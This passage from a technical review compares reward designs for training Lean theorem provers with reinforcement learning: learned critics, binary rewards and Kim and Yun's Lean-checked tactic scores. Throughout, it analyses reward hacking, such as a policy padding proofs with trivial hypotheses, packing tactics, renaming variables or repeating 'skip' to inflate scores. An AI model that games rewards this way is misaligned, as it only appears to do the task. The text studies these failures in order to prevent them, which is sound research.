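In the earlier example, the critic scores the useful states a and b at 0.2 and 0.6 and the dead end x at 0.8. With raw scores, the dead end earned 2.4 and the correct path, at a 30% success rate, earned 1.1. Under Clip with η = 0.5, the dead end earns 0. The correct path loses 0.3 at a and gains 0.3 on average from finished proofs, so it also earns 0. Clip removes the dead end's advantage, but the correct path still doesn't earn more than the dead end because the critic scores a too low. On a theorem that the policy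 never proves, the dead end would still earn more than the correct path.

How large can the credit for an unfinished attempt be? *Cliff* (2026), which rewards the part of a wrong informal solution that comes before the first mistake, derives a limit. Let λ be the credit for each token in that part, as a fraction of the credit per token in a correct solution. A correct solution always earns more in total if

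λ < (length of a correct solution) / (maximum length)

Correct solutions there were about 0.3 times the maximum length, so any λ below 0.3 is safe by this test. If the same rule applied to tactics, a three-tactic proof with a limit of 50 tactics would need λ below 0.06. Ensuring that a wrong solution never gains by getting longer requires an even smaller λ, and the main experiments in *Cliff* set λ to 0. *Cliff* adds that longer correct reasoning before a mistake deserves credit and that only padding is a problem.

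The strictest cap gives the critic's reward only if the attempt succeeds. *H²R* (2026) does this for informal mathematics, and found that 34.2% of wrong answers would otherwise have received high scores for their reasoning. Accuracy was 45.65% with the rule, 41.30% with a looser version and 39.13% without it. These percentages match 21, 19 and 18 correct answers out of 46, so the rule's gains may come from only two or three problems. Like the goal-count bonus in *Leanabell-Prover-V2*, the rule leaves the sparse-reward problem unsolved.

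Rewarding checked answers on some problems seems to be a better compromise. When Cheng and colleagues did this on a tenth of the problems, the best average for PURE, whose lowest-score rule already acts as a cap, rose from 49.3% to 53.3%. The run that collapsed at step 365 also used checked answers on a tenth of the problems, so they do not guarantee stable training. A team using Lean can check every attempt on every problem.

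### Fading the reward out

A team can also multiply the critic's reward by a weight α that falls from 1 to 0 during training. In the version of the earlier example where the dead end earned 0.5, the reward is the change in score and failed attempts keep their last score. There, the success rate the correct path needs to earn more than the dead end falls from 50% at α = 1 to 14% at α = 0.5 and 2% at α = 0.1.

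Fading does much less on theorems that the policy never proves, because the critic supplies all the reward there. With GRPO, it may have no effect until α reaches 0, because GRPO divides each attempt's reward by the standard deviation of its group, which cancels α. If four attempts fail, one with score x and three with a lower score b, the attempt with score x gets a credit of +1.73 and the others get −0.58, whether α is 1 or 0.01. To avoid this, the team could stop dividing by the standard deviation, leave out groups with no finished proof, or set the score to zero at the end of each attempt.

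Wang and colleagues lowered a weight from 0.3 to 0.05 during Reap's training. This weight controlled how strongly the critic's prediction errors changed the shared network. Lowering it did not fade out a reward, so Reap is not evidence that doing so works.

### Normalizing what the critic reads

The remaining remedies change what the critic measures. A policy may be able to raise its score by renaming a variable or adding a trivial hypothesis such as `k : n = n`. To prevent this, a program could give variables standard names, sort the hypotheses and delete those that are trivially true before passing a state to the critic.

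*NanoProof* takes a related approach in training, randomly renaming and reordering the hypotheses and changing the tactics to match. The network that supplies both tactics and scores is therefore trained on the same mathematics in many forms. During search, *NanoProof* also discards a tactic that leads back to an earlier goal on the same path, even if the hypotheses have different names or a different order. This removed 18% of otherwise valid tactics in one run, but it would not catch a tactic that adds the hypothesis `k : n = n`, because that makes a new goal. The team did not test what the renaming or the cycle check contributed.

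Normalization can remove hints the policy may need, such as the name `ih`, which often marks an induction hypothesis. A separate critic could read the normalized state while the policy reads the original. In *Aristotle*, the policy and the value function both read the earlier tactics as well as the state, which the team found reduced circular attempts. But scores then depend on the route to a state, as they do in *LeanProgress*.

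Cleaning up the display doesn't help with features that are sometimes meaningful, such as goal length. *ODIN* addresses a similar problem by training a reward model to separate an answer's length from the quality of its content. Nobody seems to have tried this with goal length in formal proving, and it could discard useful information, because short goals are often easier to prove.

### Counting every obligation

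A critic can also overrate a state because the display omits goals that still remain. In *Predicting the Next State Is Not Enough*, only 67.27% of the neighbouring steps recorded for a theorem led directly from one state to the next. The others often failed to connect because of a nested proof. If the policy writes `have k : n * n ≥ 2 * n := by nlinarith`, Lean reports no goals at the end of the inner proof, then shows the main theorem's goal again. A critic that scored the inner proof's display would treat the theorem as finished.

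The score should therefore cover every goal in the whole proof, including goals outside the current block and values that the proof has not yet chosen. This makes the critic's input longer. A rule that counts only the longest branch would still miss some of these goals. The final reward needs a recheck of the whole proof, because *NanoProof* also found that its interface to Lean had accepted some invalid proofs.

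### Charging for the work inside an action

Wang and colleagues suggest replacing Reap's penalty of one unit per action with a penalty based on running time, text length or a finer measure of complexity, but they have not tested any of these. The table compares four penalties on the two earlier proofs of `n ^ 2 > n ∧ n + 1 > n`, one using three separate tactics and one combining tactics with `<;>`. The running times assume 1 millisecond for `constructor` and 40 for each `nlinarith`.

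| Charge | Three actions | One packed action | How a policy could still lower it |
|---|---|---|---|
| One unit per action | 3 | 1 | Pack more into each action |
| Characters | 29 | 25 | Use short calls to slow solvers |
| Tactics after expansion | 3 | 3 | Let one solver do all the work |
| Running time | 81 ms | 81 ms | Avoid slow solvers even when they help |

Counting characters still favours the packed proof slightly, though far less than counting actions. The expanded count treats the two proofs alike, but a program has to work out what each combined tactic did. The tool behind *NanoProof*'s training data already splits nested proofs and chains of rewrites into separate steps for human-written proofs. It could not produce a verified conversion for 9.53% of the tactic proofs in Mathlib, and the paper names `<;>` as one of the constructs that complicate conversion.

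Running time most closely measures what Reap's packed actions concealed. The share of Lean calls that took more than a second rose from 1.85% before reinforcement learning to 9.73% after the last stage. But time varies with the machine and its load, so the same tactic could earn different rewards. Lean's heartbeats, which count memory allocations as a measure of work, vary less, and Reap already uses them to limit each tactic. The penalty should also apply to failed calls, which were slower than successful ones at every stage in Reap's records. If only successful actions were penalized, the policy could try long, unreliable tactics with no loss of reward.

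Pruning removes padding from the training data, which none of these penalties does. For each tactic except the last on a branch, *NanoProof* tries skipping it and running the next one in its place. If the rest of the proof still checks, the program deletes the tactic and starts again. In one run, this shortened 59% of the proofs longer than one tactic. If the policy adds the useless hypothesis `k : n = n` before finishing with `nlinarith`, pruning removes that line, and the remaining-step label for the starting state falls from 2 to 1. The critic is then not trained to treat adding the hypothesis as progress. Pruning works only on finished proofs, so the policy could still collect rewards for padding failed attempts.

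## Comparing a learned critic with binary and Lean-checked rewards

Training a prover without a learned critic avoids the critic's errors. A team can reward only finished proofs, or also score each tactic by whether Lean accepts it. Lean's verdict contains no learned errors, but it shows only that a tactic ran, not that it brought the proof closer to completion.

### How Lean can score each tactic

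*Rewarding the Unlikely* (2025) uses the usual binary reward of 1 for a finished proof and 0 otherwise. *Leanabell-Prover* gives failures a negative reward instead of 0. GRPO normalizes rewards within each group, so both schemes give each proof attempt the same advantage.

In *Process-Verified Reinforcement Learning for Theorem Proving via Lean*, Kim and Yun kept the binary reward and added a score for each tactic. The prover writes a whole proof, and Lean then reports which tactics raised errors. The scores are:

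- 1 for every tactic in a successful proof
- −0.05 for a tactic that comes before the first error in a failed proof
- −0.1 for the tactic with the first error and for every tactic after it

Kim and Yun call the last of these the first-error rule. They use it because the prover wrote the later tactics as a continuation of a proof that was already broken. They subtract the theorem's success rate across attempts from each score, then add the result to the credit of the tactic's first token. That token usually determines the keyword, such as `intro` or `have`, and so the kind of step. Every token also gets the ordinary GRPO credit for the whole attempt.

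Suppose the prover makes four attempts at the running theorem. One succeeds with `nlinarith`. Another applies `clear h` and then fails with `nlinarith`, and a third applies `exfalso` and then fails. The fourth writes `nlinarith [hn]`, which raises an error because there is no hypothesis called `hn`. The last column shows what the credit would be if the successful attempt had failed too.

| Tactic | Lean's verdict | Score | First-token credit, one success in four | First-token credit, no success |
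|---|---|---|---|---|
| `nlinarith` at the start | Proof finished | 1 | +2.48 | n/a |
| `clear h` | Accepted | −0.05 | −0.88 | −0.05 |
| `exfalso` | Accepted | −0.05 | −0.88 | −0.05 |
| `nlinarith` after `clear h` | Error | −0.1 | −0.93 | −0.10 |
| `nlinarith [hn]` | Error | −0.1 | −0.93 | −0.10 |

When one attempt succeeds, most of the difference comes from the ordinary credit, which is +1.73 for the success and −0.58 for each failure. When none succeeds, the ordinary credit is 0 and only the tactic scores remain. These are higher for `clear h` and `exfalso`, which are dead ends, than for `nlinarith [hn]`, which needs only one name corrected to give a proof.

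This is the same mistake a critic makes when it overrates the state after `clear h`, but much smaller. The scores of an accepted and a rejected tactic differ by 0.05, and neither is above 0.

### Results against the simpler rewards

Kim and Yun tested the method on two provers with 7 billion parameters, STP-Lean and a version of DeepSeek-Prover-V1.5 that they had first trained further on proofs from the same source. They trained each prover on 10,000 theorems with four attempts per theorem. The tactic-only runs used the tactic scores without the ordinary GRPO credit. The table shows the share of theorems solved with 64 attempts and the standard deviations.

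| Training reward | STP-Lean, miniF2F | STP-Lean, ProofNet | DeepSeek-Prover, miniF2F | DeepSeek-Prover, ProofNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No reinforcement learning | 56.7 ± 0.2% | 19.1 ± 0.4% | 57.2 ± 0.2% | 17.7 ± 0% |
| Finished proofs only | 57.9 ± 0.5% | 19.0 ± 0.3% | 57.4 ± 0.4% | 17.6 ± 0.8% |
| Tactic scores only | 56.8 ± 0.6% | 17.9 ± 0.8% | 57.8 ± 1.0% | 17.6 ± 0.3% |
| Both | 59.2 ± 0.5% | 19.0 ± 0.3% | 57.8 ± 0.4% | 18.5 ± 0.3% |

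Using both rewards beat rewarding only finished proofs in seven of eight comparisons and tied in the other. With 64 attempts, the gain on miniF2F with STP-Lean was 1.3 points, or about three theorems out of 244. The other three gains were 0, 0.4 and 0.9 points. With 32 attempts, the four gains were 1.4, 1.2, 1.0 and 0.8 points.

That consistency is the best evidence for the method, because each gain alone is within the noise or close to it. If two results each have a standard deviation of 0.5, their difference has a standard deviation of about 0.7, so a gain of 1.3 is less than two standard deviations, as are the other six gains. The eight comparisons are also less independent than they seem, since they come from only two provers.

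The spreads probably also understate the uncertainty. Provers trained without reinforcement learning have them too, so they presumably measure random variation in sampling proofs, not in training. The tactic-only version of STP-Lean solved slightly more of ProofNet with 32 attempts (18.3%) than with 64 (17.9%), which can only be chance.

### Did the gain come from Lean's step information?

Kim and Yun also ran STP-Lean with a score of −0.1 for every tactic in a failed proof. A tactic's score then depends only on whether the whole proof succeeded, not on which tactic Lean reported as failing. The only part of the tactic-level method that remains is the extra credit on first tokens.

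| Training reward | miniF2F, 32 attempts | miniF2F, 64 attempts | ProofNet, 32 attempts | ProofNet, 64 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finished proofs only | 55.7 ± 1.0% | 57.9 ± 0.5% | 17.4 ± 0.6% | 19.0 ± 0.3% |
| Plus −0.1 for every tactic in a failed proof | 57.7 ± 0.2% | 58.7 ± 0.8% | 17.6 ± 0.6% | 18.1 ± 0.6% |
| Plus −0.05 before the first error and −0.1 from it onwards | 57.1 ± 0.8% | 59.2 ± 0.5% | 18.6 ± 0.3% | 19.0 ± 0.3% |

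On miniF2F, both versions gained about 1.4 points on average over rewarding only finished proofs, so the gain there did not require information about which tactic failed. On ProofNet, distinguishing accepted from rejected tactics added about a point, so this information may matter there.

Where the credit goes seems to matter at least as much. On miniF2F with 64 attempts, spreading each tactic's credit over all its tokens gave 57.8% and putting it on the last token gave 57.5%, both about the same as the 57.9% from rewarding only finished proofs. Kim and Yun also tried crediting each tactic with the rewards of later tactics, which made training unstable and gave 57.5%.

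### Valid tactics that lead nowhere

An accepted tactic in a failed proof always scores below 0, so a prover can't gain reward by adding harmless steps to one. If it adds the useless fact `k : n = n` ten times and then fails, each addition scores −0.05. In a successful proof, a useless tactic scores 1 like every other tactic. This does not seem to have caused much padding, since Kim and Yun report that average proof length stayed stable during training. With TacticZero's hand-set rewards, by contrast, a prover could gain reward by opening and closing trivial subgoals.

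The bigger limitation is that Lean doesn't measure whether a step was a good idea. Kim and Yun illustrate this with a 2019 International Mathematical Olympiad problem about functions f on the integers that satisfy f(2a) + 2f(b) = f(f(a + b)). Their trained prover substituted nine pairs of small numbers for a and b, simplified the resulting equations and called `omega`, a tactic for linear integer arithmetic. The goal was a statement about an unknown function, which `omega` doesn't handle, so it failed and scored −0.1. The substitutions had wasted the attempt, but each scored −0.05 because Lean had accepted it.

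Liu, Yu and colleagues write in *Save the Good Prefix* that learned reward models for informal mathematics often give noisy step scores, and that recent benchmarks test whether a model can find the first incorrect step. Lean always finds the first tactic it rejects, but the first mistake may be an earlier tactic that it accepted, such as a `clear h` that removes a hypothesis the proof needs.

A critic could in principle penalize the substitutions, if its training data included enough similar dead ends.

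### Ending the attempt at the first failed tactic

*Peano Player* (ICML 2026) also uses Lean-style feedback without a critic, but penalizes errors much more heavily. Its prover works one tactic at a time and sees the proof state after each one. It gets a reward for closing a proof, and a failed tactic ends the attempt with a penalty of the same size. According to the paper, earlier methods give a failed tactic only a minor penalty and let the prover keep writing.

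The experiments used a small artificial environment of equations about the Peano numbers, the natural numbers built from 0 by repeatedly adding 1. A program generated an unlimited supply of provable theorems at chosen levels of difficulty. Showing the prover the proof state and penalizing failed tactics each raised the share of theorems solved. Relative to the strongest baseline, the two changes together more than quadrupled that share overall and increased it tenfold at the hardest level.

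These gains are far larger than those of Kim and Yun, but they may not carry over to Lean. Provers such as AlphaProof and Reap already receive the state after every tactic, which is one of the two improvements. The environment also generates only provable theorems and can start with easy ones, while training sets for Lean provers include many theorems that the policy can't prove and some that are false.

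Third, ending an attempt at the first error is severe for a prover that makes many errors. Before reinforcement learning, Lean accepted 58.1% of Reap's calls. At that rate, about 7% of attempts would get through five tactics without an error. Search provers avoid this by discarding a failed tactic and trying another.

A large penalty can also change which behaviour earns the most. Suppose a proof earns 1, a failed tactic earns −1, and an attempt that uses up its steps earns 0. On the running theorem, a policy whose finishing tactic works a quarter of the time earns 0.25 − 0.75 = −0.5 on average by trying it, but 0 by repeating `skip`, which never fails. Trying the finishing tactic is better than repeating `skip` only if it works more than half the time. With a binary reward, trying it is better whenever it has any chance of success. *Peano Player*'s results suggest that this was not a serious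 problem in its environment, but it could be one on hard theorems.

### No direct comparison with a learned critic

Nobody appears to have published an experiment that trains the same formal prover once on a learned critic's scores and once on binary rewards. Kim and Yun did not compare their method with a learned critic. They considered the comparison infeasible because they knew of no dataset of step-by-step correctness labels for Lean. That conclusion seems too strong, since search can produce labels without human annotation, as in *LeanProgress*.

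Some projects come close to making this comparison. Ji, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Expected Value Alignment for Generative Reward Modeling in Formal Mathematics Verification*, trained Leibniz, a 1.5-billion-parameter reward model for Lean, but left training a prover with it to future work. *NanoProof* trains a critic alongside its policy but uses it to guide search, and its only ablation removed a method for sampling more varied tactics. Wang and colleagues switched off the critic in Reap, but only during search with the finished prover. *Leanabell-Prover-V2* compared extra rewards with a binary one, but the extra rewards were hand-written rather than learned.

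The results from informal mathematics are mixed. Gao, Xu and colleagues found that adding raw process scores lowered accuracy, while PURE performed about as well as a reward based on checking the answer. Neither result is strong evidence about Lean, where the final check covers the whole argument and not just the answer.

A fair test in Lean would need four runs from the same starting model, with the same total compute:

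1. Binary reward with four attempts per theorem.
2. Binary reward with more attempts per theorem, using the compute that the critic's labels would take.
3. Binary reward plus scores for tactics that Lean accepts or rejects.
4. Binary reward plus a critic's scores, with the critic's score set to zero at the end of each attempt.

The second run matters because a critic could appear to help when the gain came only from its team doing more searching. The fourth run should credit each tactic separately, since crediting whole attempts would cancel the critic's contribution under GRPO. The main result should be the number of theorems proved that the starting model could not prove, because a critic can help most with those.

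### Which option fits which prover

Without that experiment, the choice depends on reasoning about the theorems and the budget. Four conditions matter most.

On short proofs, the prover succeeds often enough that extra signals add little to a binary reward. On longer proofs, the best reward depends on why attempts fail. If they fail mainly because Lean rejects a tactic, Lean-checked scores target the problem directly, and reducing errors helps more as proofs get longer. Suppose a proof succeeds whenever no tactic raises an error. Cutting the error rate per tactic from 20% to 10% then raises the success rate of a three-tactic proof from 51% to 73%, and that of a ten-tactic proof from 11% to 35%. If most failed attempts instead contain many accepted tactics that make no progress, as in the 2019 Olympiad example, only a critic could provide the missing signal. A team can tell which case applies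 by reading a sample of failed attempts.

**Share of theorems already solved.** GRPO learns from a binary reward only when a group of attempts includes both a success and a failure. The table shows how often that happens.

| Chance that one attempt succeeds | Mixed group, 4 attempts | Mixed group, 32 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.4% | 3% |
| 1% | 4% | 28% |
| 10% | 34% | 97% |
| 50% | 88% | nearly 100% |

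For theorems that the policy solves in 1% to 10% of attempts, making more attempts is a simple alternative to adding a new reward. *Leanabell-Prover* used 32 attempts per theorem and chose its training theorems by how many of 32 attempts had passed. Kim and Yun used only four attempts per theorem, so making more might have given them part of the benefit they got from tactic scores.

Sampling more attempts helps little on theorems that the policy proves less than 0.1% of the time. Lean-checked scores still teach the policy to avoid errors on these theorems. A critic could also guide it toward a proof, but the policy would rarely finish a proof that could correct the critic's mistakes.

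**Compute for checking.** Lean-checked scores take almost no extra compute for a prover that writes whole proofs, because Lean has to check each proof anyway. Compute does increase with the number of attempts, so with Kim and Yun's 15-second limit, checking four attempts at each of 10,000 theorems takes at most about 170 hours of processor time, and checking 32 attempts at each takes at most about 1,330. A shorter limit saves time but can hurt training. Kim and Yun got their worst results with a 5-second limit, because even fairly simple proofs often took longer. Limits of 10 to 15 seconds sometimes did better than 30.

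*Local Look-Ahead Guidance via Verifier-in-the-Loop for Automated Theorem Proving* uses Lean's feedback during the proof instead of waiting for a complete attempt, citing the large amount of compute that complete attempts take. Checking each tactic as the prover writes it saves the time needed to finish a broken attempt, but the prover has to wait for Lean at every step.

The time limit also creates a small loophole in the tactic scores. Kim and Yun gave a score of 0 to every tactic in a timed-out proof, but −0.05 to an accepted tactic in a failed proof. On a theorem that the policy never proves, attempts that time out would therefore be penalized less than attempts that fail within the limit. Giving timed-out attempts −0.1 would remove the difference.

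**Supply of labelled states.** Binary and Lean-checked rewards need no labels, while a critic needs many labelled states that the current policy reaches. If the true chance of finishing from a state is about one half, 25 attempts estimate it to within about 0.1. Labelling 10,000 states this way takes 250,000 attempts, more than six times as many as one pass through 10,000 theorems at four attempts each. The team also has to renew the labels as the policy changes.

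A critic that generalizes well can need fewer attempts per state, so a team that already runs large searches may get most of its labels with little extra compute. But if the team has few refuted goals to add to those labels, a Lean-checked score is the safer addition to the binary reward.
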